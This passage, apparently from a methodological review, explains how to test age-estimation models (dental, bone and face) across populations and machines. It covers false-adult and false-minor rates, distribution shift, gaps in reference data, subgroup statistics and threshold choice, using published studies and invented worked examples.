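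The higher-scoring program identified the sex correctly in 41 of the 50 images, or 82%, compared with 85% in the internal test. The 95% confidence interval for 41 out of 50 runs from about 69% to 90%, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 16 points below the internal result to 5 points above it. The other program was right in 39 images, which is too small a difference to justify choosing one program over the other.

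The age results are just as uncertain. The better program's MAE was 7.85 years on the 50 images and 7.20 years in the internal test. If the errors varied as much as in the internal test, the interval around 7.85 runs from about 5.8 to 9.9 years. The 50 people were aged 18 to 81, so the test included no minors and only about four men and four women per decade of age.

The main problem, which a larger sample from the same source would not have solved, is that all 50 radiographs came from the same university and X-ray machine as the training images. They differed only in dating from 2014 to 2016 instead of 2011 to 2013. This test therefore falls in cell A of the table of populations and machines. It tests whether the programs still work a few years later, which is useful to that university. Ocak and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger samples from several centres.

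### Why one good external result is not enough

A model can pass even a large test at a different hospital because the new patients happen to resemble those it was trained on. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, using models that predict whether cancer will return within five years of liver surgery. They trained models on each hospital's patients and tested them on patients from the others. Their main measure was the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted risk and how often the cancer returned.

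Models trained at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore had a calibration error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but nearly 0.35 in Graz, Austria. Testing only in Rotterdam and Yokohama would have missed this failure, even though the two cities are on different continents from Baltimore and from each other. About a quarter of the patients there were free of cancer after five years, close to the 22% in Baltimore, compared with 62% in Graz. The 40-point gap between Baltimore and Graz probably explains most of the error, because the models carried the high average risk of their training patients over to Graz. Age mimicry works in much the same way, with an age estimator carrying over the age distribution of its training population.

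Geographic distance was a poor guide to how similar two hospitals' patients were. In Cleveland, which is in the same country as Baltimore, 54% of patients were free of cancer after five years. Across all pairs of hospitals, the calibration error tended to be larger when the patients differed more, with rank correlations of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Each correlation is less certain than one from 20 independent pairs, because its 20 pairs reuse the same five hospitals.

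Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured similarity for each patient instead of each hospital. They predicted death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure, training on data from four Dutch hospitals and testing on a fifth, and repeated this until each of the five had been the test site. They measured similarity with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations poorly, so a large error indicates an unusual patient.

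Predictions were worse than in the internal test at four of the five hospitals. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues gave more weight to outside patients who resembled the training patients, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of those four. It remained at the other, which suggests a problem with the model itself or a different link between the patients' characteristics and their risk. At all five hospitals, predictions were worse for patients who differed from the training patients than for those who resembled them. Part of that difference may arise only because the dissimilar patients died more often, since the score used gets worse as deaths become more common, even if every predicted risk is right.

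A review of other medical software shows that external results can be uneven. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found only six studies of CT and MRI software that met their criteria, which included reporting both internal and external results. The median fall in AUC was small, about 0.03. But one program for detecting neck fractures fell from 94% to 70% specificity when tested on older trauma patients, while its sensitivity hardly changed. A test on younger patients might have shown no loss.

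None of these three papers tested an age estimator, and the models of Bertsimas and Azizmalayeri used tables of clinical data instead of images, but the same reasoning applies to age estimators. A tester can choose some sites that resemble the training data and some that differ in ages, dental health or machines, then report how large the differences are. The dental model's good results on four unseen populations would be more informative with a measure of these differences, because readers could judge whether a fifth population was further from the training data than those four. Its developers can't share their X-rays, but they might be able to share a network that measures how similar other X-rays are to theirs.

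### Countries without reference data

A tester can hold out a population only if someone has images of its people with documented ages. In *Age estimation in the living* (2021), Cummaudo, De Angelis and colleagues mapped the published studies of how bones and teeth mature. The 200 studies of bones and 439 of teeth covered 98 countries, but very unevenly. Only 11 of Africa's 54 countries had any data on bones, and 10 of the 23 African papers came from South Africa. For most of western and central Africa, including Liberia, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, they found no data on either bones or teeth. Several eastern European countries, including Ukraine and Belarus, had no data on teeth.

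Some countries have data, but not for the ages that matter most. Just over a third of the European dental studies included people around 18. All the data from Zambia, Tunisia, Gambia and Syria came from people under 18, so the data can't be used to measure how often a method would classify an adult as a minor. Cummaudo and colleagues call for tests on people aged 16 to 22.

Newer African studies have mostly covered other parts of the continent:

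- In Uganda, Mutebi, Kamulegeya and colleagues (2022), in *Determination of age reference standards based on mandibular third molar root development*, used radiographs of 671 patients aged 10 to 22 whose ages they took from identity cards or birth certificates.
- In South Africa, *Studying eruption patterns of mandibular third molars for forensic age assessment* added 670 radiographs, and Wirtz and colleagues examined 904.
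- In Egypt, Kaka, Haiba and colleagues (2025), in *Age estimation using dental and hand-wrist radiography*, studied children's teeth and hands.

In *Assessing the accuracy of the third molar eruption* (May 2025), Angelakopoulos, Sharma and colleagues repeated that many western and central African countries had no data. They cited the 2021 map and did not run a new search, so they may have missed a few local studies, but the gap seems largely unchanged. Errors can be frequent for the people affected, since several algorithms in NIST's tests did worst on West African faces. The gap has narrowed in Georgia, where Cummaudo and colleagues found no data on bones but the Deeplasia team has since collected patients' hand X-rays.

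### X-raying healthy children

Wirtz and colleagues write that legal and ethical reasons rule out X-raying healthy people for research alone. Reference studies therefore mostly reuse images that doctors and dentists took for treatment, and the ages in them depend on who needs treatment. For example, the South African radiographs of Angelakopoulos and colleagues came from an orthodontic clinic and include 160 people aged 14 but only 29 aged 23. A large archive lets researchers choose a more even sample, such as that of Wirtz and colleagues, which had 53 to 75 people in each year of age from 12 to 26.

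Children X-rayed only for research gain nothing from the X-ray, and many are too young to consent. Border agencies might also use the results in decisions against other children from the same country. But if researchers leave these children out, courts will judge them by methods that nobody has tested on people like them. The radiation from one dental X-ray is a weak objection, because Ocak and colleagues give the dose of a panoramic radiograph as 0.002 to 0.010 millisieverts, at most about two days' worth of natural background radiation. Practice has varied, and the Los Angeles hand atlas, for example, consists of X-rays of healthy children.

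A test needs reliable birth dates as well as X-rays. According to UNICEF figures cited by Cummaudo and colleagues, only 4% of young children in Liberia and 16% in Chad had their births registered in the early 2010s. Wirtz and colleagues report that more than half of the world's 150 million unregistered children live in sub-Saharan Africa.

It is better to start with people whose births a hospital, vaccination programme or research project recorded at the time, and who later had an X-ray for medical reasons. Using existing X-rays exposes no child to extra radiation, but researchers still need permission to reuse them. Families who can afford dental care may also differ from those who can't. Meanwhile, an expert who assesses someone from Liberia or Chad can state in the report that no published test of the method covers that population.

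## Measuring error and reading the results

A tester can miss a failure in a small group by averaging the error over the whole test set, even if the people and images were chosen well. Suppose 95% of a test set has an MAE of 2 years and the other 5% has an MAE of 4 years. The overall MAE is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.1 years. The error is twice as large in the small group, but including that group raises the overall MAE by only 0.1 years. An MAE of 8 years in the small group would still raise the overall MAE to only 2.3 years.

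An average error can also hide poor performance at a particular age. SwinAge, the model that checks Indian identity records, has an overall MAE of 2.94 years, but Athar and colleagues found that it estimates 21.4% of people with a declared age of 60 or over to be under 60.

### Measures that locate a failure

A tester calculates the measures in this table separately for every group and machine.

| Measure | Formula |
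|---|---|
| Mean signed error at one age | sum of the errors of people that age ÷ number of people that age |
| Slope, b | Σ(age − mean age)(estimate − mean estimate) ÷ Σ(age − mean age)² |
| Average estimate at 18 | mean estimate + b × (18 − mean age) |
| False-adult rate | minors with an estimate of 18 or over ÷ all minors |
| False-minor rate | adults with an estimate under 18 ÷ all adults |
| Coverage | people whose true age is inside their prediction interval ÷ all people with an interval |
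| Rejection rate | images with no estimate ÷ all images submitted |

The slope, b, shows how strongly the model pulls estimates towards the middle. It comes from fitting the line estimate = intercept + b × age. *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* treats a slope near one and an intercept near zero as signs of little bias. The intercept is hard to interpret on its own, though, because it is the line's value at age zero. In the first section's worked example, the average estimate is 4 + 0.8 × age. The intercept is 4, but the average estimate for an 18-year-old is 18.4, only 0.4 years too high. For a legal threshold of 18, the line's value at that age is therefore more useful to report.

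A straight line can also miss an error confined to one age. If a model overestimated only 17-year-olds, the line for ages 10 to 30 would hardly change. The mean signed error for each year of age would show the error.

The false-adult rate is calculated over minors and the false-minor rate over adults, so a tester needs enough people in both groups. Some systems leave cases near the threshold undecided. When Athar and colleagues counted only estimates at least 1.8 years from 18, the same SwinAge model's false-adult rate fell from 5.67% to 2.15% and its false-minor rate from 2.35% to 0.78%. The system would send people with estimates between 16.2 and 19.8 for a document check, so a fair report also gives the percentage of minors and of adults sent for one. It should also state whether the developer fixed the margin in advance or chose it after seeing the test results, which would make the error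 rates look better than they should.

Rejected images can distort the other measures. Suppose a model rejects 40 of 200 minors' images in one group and classifies 16 of the other 160 minors as adults. The false-adult rate is 10% among those with an estimate. If the model had given an estimate for all 200, the rate could have been anywhere from 8%, with none of the 40 classified as adults, to 28%, with all of them classified as adults. If a rejection leads to a longer assessment, people in a group with many rejections also face longer assessments more often.

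### Test sets with different age ranges

Two studies can report very different errors for equally good models because one tested a wider range of ages. In *Mind the gap*, de Lange and colleagues trained the same kind of model on two collections of brain scans. The model combines many decision trees and is not a deep network, but the age range affects the errors of both kinds of model in the same way.

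| | UK Biobank | Cam-CAN |
|---|---|---|
| People | 37,156 | 622 |
| Ages | 45–82 | 18–87 |
| MAE, years | 4.14 | 7.40 |
| Correlation of estimate with age | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Root mean squared error, years | 5.17 | 9.13 |
| Standard deviation of the ages, years | 7.5 | 18.4 |

The UK Biobank model has a much lower MAE than the Cam-CAN model but also a lower correlation. The last two rows show why the two measures disagree. Always guessing the average age gives a root mean squared error equal to the standard deviation of the ages. The UK Biobank model's error is 31% below this baseline, and the Cam-CAN model's is 50% below. The Cam-CAN model therefore predicted age better relative to the range of ages it was tested on, despite its larger error and much smaller training set.

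The same trained model can also get different scores depending on the age range of the test group. De Lange and colleagues trained a model on UK Biobank participants aged 45 to 82, with an average age of 64, and tested it on groups with progressively higher minimum ages. The last column can be calculated from the two before it. All figures except the age ranges are in years.

| Ages tested | Mean signed error | Standard deviation of errors | Root mean squared error |
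|---|---|---|---|
| 45–82 | −0.05 | 5.28 | 5.3 |
| 55–82 | −1.96 | 4.75 | 5.1 |
| 60–82 | −4.01 | 4.46 | 6.0 |
| 65–82 | −6.42 | 4.34 | 7.7 |

Narrowing the age range reduced the scatter of the errors. But the remaining group's average age was further above 64, so the model's tendency to predict ages close to the training average produced a larger underestimate. A hospital that tested this model only on pensioners might wrongly blame its scanner for the error.

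Correlation falls as the age range narrows, even if the errors stay the same size. If an image gives a person's age plus independent noise with standard deviation s, and the ages in the test have standard deviation t, the correlation is

t/√(t² + s²).

The correlation between estimated and true age depends on how widely ages vary in the test group. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 years and are unrelated to true age, the correlation is 0.89 when true ages have a standard deviation of 3 years and 0.55 when they have a standard deviation of 1 year. Comparing two dental models' performance at 18 therefore requires testing both on people of the same ages, preferably the same people. Correlation also ignores any constant offset, so a model that overestimated everyone's age by five years could still have a correlation close to one.

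### Matching the ages of two groups

Two groups in one test can also differ in age. A tester can correct for this by giving each person the weight

weight = target share of that age ÷ that age's share of the person's group,

and then calculating weighted averages. The invented example below has 400 minors in each group.

| | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| 15-year-olds | 100 | 300 |
| 17-year-olds | 300 | 100 |
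| False-adult rate at 15 | 5% | 5% |
| False-adult rate at 17 | 30% | 34% |
| Unweighted false-adult rate | 23.8% | 12.3% |
| Rate with equal shares of both ages | 17.5% | 19.5% |

The model does no worse for group P than for group Q at either age. P's unweighted rate is almost twice Q's only because most of P's members are 17. To give the two ages equal shares of each group, the tester weights P's 15-year-olds by 0.5/0.25 = 2 and its 17-year-olds by 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. For Q, the weights are 0.67 for 15-year-olds and 2 for 17-year-olds.

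Weighting makes the result less precise because it relies more on fewer people. The effective number of people is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For each of these groups, it is 300 instead of 400. Weighting also can't compensate for ages that are missing from one group.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of comparison for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. It shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups if the groups differ. Matching on the outcome removes the gap only if people with the same outcome produce similar data in every group and the model doesn't use group membership as an input. Applied to age estimation, this suggests that if a gap remains after age matching,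 people of the same age have different-looking images in the two groups. The difference could come from their bodies or from the equipment.

They also warn that a model can pass such a matched comparison and still fit the data badly, so a tester needs the error rates as well as the gap. Matching can also hide the error that a group experiences. If one group's photographs are blurrier because officers take them at night, matching on blur would show only how the model performs when the groups' photographs are equally sharp.

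### Two groups and two machines, step by step

The next dataset is also invented. A dental clinic tests a model on 4,000 patients with documented ages, spread evenly from 14 up to the 22nd birthday. Group 1, which resembles the training population, makes up 90% of the patients, and group 2 makes up 10%. The clinic X-rayed half of each group on its old machine, the same type used for the training images, and half on a new one, depending on which room was free. For each combination of group and machine, the errors follow a bell curve that doesn't change with age. The prediction interval always extends 2.75 years either side of the estimate.

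| | People | Mean signed error | Standard deviation of errors | MAE | False-adult rate | False-minor rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, old machine | 1,800 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.12 | 14% | 14% | 95% |
| Group 1, new machine | 1,800 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.12 | 14% | 14% | 95% |
| Group 2, old machine | 200 | +1.0 | 1.4 | 1.39 | 30% | 5% | 89% |
| Group 2, new machine | 200 | +1.0 | 2.4 | 2.08 | 35% | 13% | 71% |

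The clinic first compares its overall MAE, 1.18 years, with the 1.12 years from the developer's internal test. It can conclude that the average error has barely changed, but not that the model works for both groups.

It then calculates the mean signed error for each group and finds zero for group 1 and +1.0 for group 2, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. The groups have the same mix of ages, so the clinic doesn't need to weight the results. The clinic knows that the model overestimates the ages of group 2, but it doesn't know why.

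The offset in group 2 is the same on both machines, and group 1 has no offset on either, so the new machine is not the main cause. With 200 people in each combination of group and machine, a machine effect of up to about 0.4 years in group 2 is still possible. The main cause could be earlier tooth development, different dental treatment or less reliable birth records. The scatter is larger only for group 2 on the new machine, so neither the group nor the machine alone explains it.

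The clinic then recalibrates the model by estimating the offset from other group 2 patients and subtracting 1.0 years from every group 2 estimate. The Georgian team similarly fitted separate corrections for girls and boys.

| After recalibration | Mean signed error | Standard deviation of errors | MAE | False-adult rate | False-minor rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, both machines | 0 | 1.4 | 1.12 | 14% | 14% | 95% |
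| Group 2, old machine | 0 | 1.4 | 1.12 | 14% | 14% | 95% |
| Group 2, new machine | 0 | 2.4 | 1.91 | 23% | 23% | 75% |

The correction solves the whole problem on the old machine. On the new machine, it removes the average error but leaves the scatter for group 2 unchanged. Minors in group 2 still have a 23% chance of being classified as adults on the new machine, compared with 14% for other minors, and a quarter of the group's prediction intervals there miss the true age. A clinic that checked only mean signed errors would miss these problems, because the model is now unbiased on average on both machines.

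The overall MAE after recalibration is 1.16 years, almost back to the internal result. A reader who saw only this figure could not tell that one cell still has a serious problem.

### Small groups and many comparisons

The cell with the problem contains only 100 minors, so its false-adult rate of 23% has a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 32%. Rates for smaller groups can be almost uninformative. In a content moderation example from *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), a system wrongly flagged two of 12 harmless items in one language group, a rate of 17% with an interval of 5% to 45%. That rate was eight percentage points higher than the rate for English items, but a test with so few items had only about an 11% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

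*KAISEN* (2026) points out that when an error rate covers only positive cases, the number that matters is the number of positive cases in the smaller group, not the group's total size. For a false-adult rate, the positive cases are minors, so a group of 500 people with only 12 minors is too small to give a precise rate.

If a test finds no significant gap for a small group, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling the result unresolved instead of treating the model as fair. It also recommends reporting the number of people, the confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Athar and colleagues had 42 photographs of 26 transgender people and reasonably chose not to report an error for them, so SwinAge's accuracy for that group is unknown.

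Large gaps can also arise by chance when a tester compares many groups. A common summary of the gap is the highest group rate minus the lowest. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) notes that this difference can never be negative, so it has to be compared with the difference expected by chance. Suppose 12 groups of 100 minors all have a true false-adult rate of 10%. Each measured rate would have a standard error of three percentage points, and the highest and lowest would differ by about ten points on average, by chance alone.

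*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes software that corrects for multiple comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the true rates were equal. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. In the worked dataset, the gap between 23% and 14% has a p-value of about 0.01. This would be significant for a single comparison, but not as the smallest of six p-values, for which the limit is 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

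The scatter of the errors provides much stronger evidence than the false-adult rate from the same patients. For group 2 on the new machine, the standard deviation of 2.4 years has a confidence interval of about 2.2 to 2.6, far above the 1.4 years in the other cells. The false-adult rate depends only on which side of 18 each estimate falls, while the standard deviation uses the size of every error. A tester with few minors should therefore examine the size of the errors as well as counting estimates on the wrong side of 18.

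Sutariya and Petersen also warn against looking through the results and testing only the groups that stand out, because the correction for multiple comparisons works only if it includes every comparison the tester made. To limit the number of comparisons, they compare each group with people who differ from it in every characteristic, for example women under 25 with men of 25 or over. This works poorly for age estimators if age is one of the characteristics, because their errors depend strongly on age. Comparing girls from one region with boys of matching ages from the other regions would avoid that problem.

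Estimates for small groups can also use data from larger ones. Herlihy and Dudík (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, fit one regression across all the groups and report much more accurate estimates for small groups than separate averages give. The estimate for girls from one region on one machine can then use data from other girls, other people from the region and other people imaged on that machine. But a regression with only separate effects for group and machine would understate the scatter in the worked dataset, where the problem comes from the combination of group and machine. Herlihy and Dudík test how well the regression fits, which can reveal a missing combination if there are enough data.

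### Equal thresholds or equal error rates

After recalibration, the clinic has to decide whether to use the same threshold for everyone. The table shows three possible rules.

| Rule | False-adult rate, group 2 on new machine | False-adult rate, everyone else | False-minor rate, group 2 on new machine | False-minor rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 18 for all | 23% | 14% | 23% | 14% |
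| 18.9 for group 2 on the new machine, 18 for others | 14% | 14% | 34% | 14% |
| 18.9 for all | 14% | 6% | 34% | 28% |

A single threshold is easy to explain, and officials don't need to know which group a person belongs to. However, children of the same age in different groups then face different risks. Separate thresholds can give them equal protection, but here they also cause the model to misclassify a third of group 2's adults on the new machine.

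No pair of thresholds can make both error rates equal in this example, because the model is less precise for one cell. If the groups differed only by the one-year offset, setting the threshold one year higher for group 2 would equalise both rates. A tester should therefore check whether a gap comes from an offset or from scatter before recommending a threshold.

Sutariya and Petersen give a similar example from medical imaging, a network they trained to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. At one shared threshold, its specificity differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC did not. Its ROC curves for Black and White patients were similar, so it separated healthy from unhealthy patients about equally well in both groups, but the shared threshold fell at a different point on each curve. The remedy is clearer here, because separate thresholds for each group could remove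 most of a gap like this one.

Where a false-adult decision could put a child in adult detention, the strongest case is for a maximum false-adult rate that every group must meet. In the last row of the table, a single threshold achieves this but misclassifies many more adults as minors. In this example, the clinic would do better to use the old machine for everyone whose age is in doubt. Both error rates would then be 14% in both groups, though the clinic would still need to know who belongs to group 2 in order to apply the one-year correction.

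### What the guidance asks for

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items that studies of medical prediction models should report. Several of them would expose the failures described here:

- performance in key subgroups, with confidence intervals
- differences between the training and test data, including the distribution of important characteristics
- whether researchers prepared the data and determined the outcome in the same way for all sociodemographic groups
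- any recalibration, overall or for particular groups, and the performance afterwards
- the reason for the sample size

The guideline covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so a study of an age estimator could comply by giving an MAE for each group without reporting a false-adult rate. ISO/IEC 27566-1, a standard for age checks, is closer to what is needed to evaluate an age threshold. According to Athar and colleagues, it calls for false positive and false negative rates and for similar error rates across demographic groups.

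IOFOS's *Recommendations for Quality Assurance* (2026) for dental age assessment require experts who report on individuals to include a statement of uncertainty. The study behind a method must have proven ages, an adequate sample, an even spread of ages and published measures of scatter. The expert must also discuss sources of error, such as a difference between the person and the reference population, and quantify their effect where possible. IOFOS does not ask for false-adult rates by group, so an expert could follow the recommendations and still not know how often the method fails for people like the one being assessed.

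The recommendations also suggest that experts may give the probability that a person is above or below an age limit. This probability depends on the ages of the people being assessed as well as the model's error rates. Suppose a model has a false-adult rate and a false-minor rate of 14% each. If half of the people assessed are minors, 14% of those it classifies as adults are really minors. If 80% are minors, the figure is 39%. An expert who gives such a probability therefore needs to state what mix of ages it assumes.

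Under IOFOS's parallel recommendations on bone age, the expert should state explicitly whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim that the person has passed the legal threshold. The expert must use reference studies that suit the person's sex and population and the type of imaging, such as X-ray, CT or MRI. The recommendations do not mention differences between machines of the same type, although these can change a model's results considerably.

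Published research falls well short of these requests. Fewer than half of the studies reviewed by Bugelli and colleagues analysed a legal age threshold, and those that did generally reported accuracies of 85% to 96%. Few fully reported sensitivity, specificity or calibration. Researchers could supply much of this missing information without taking new X-rays. Even if privacy rules prevent them from sharing images, they may be able to share a de-identified table of each person's age, estimated age, group and machine, which others could use to calculate the missing error rates.
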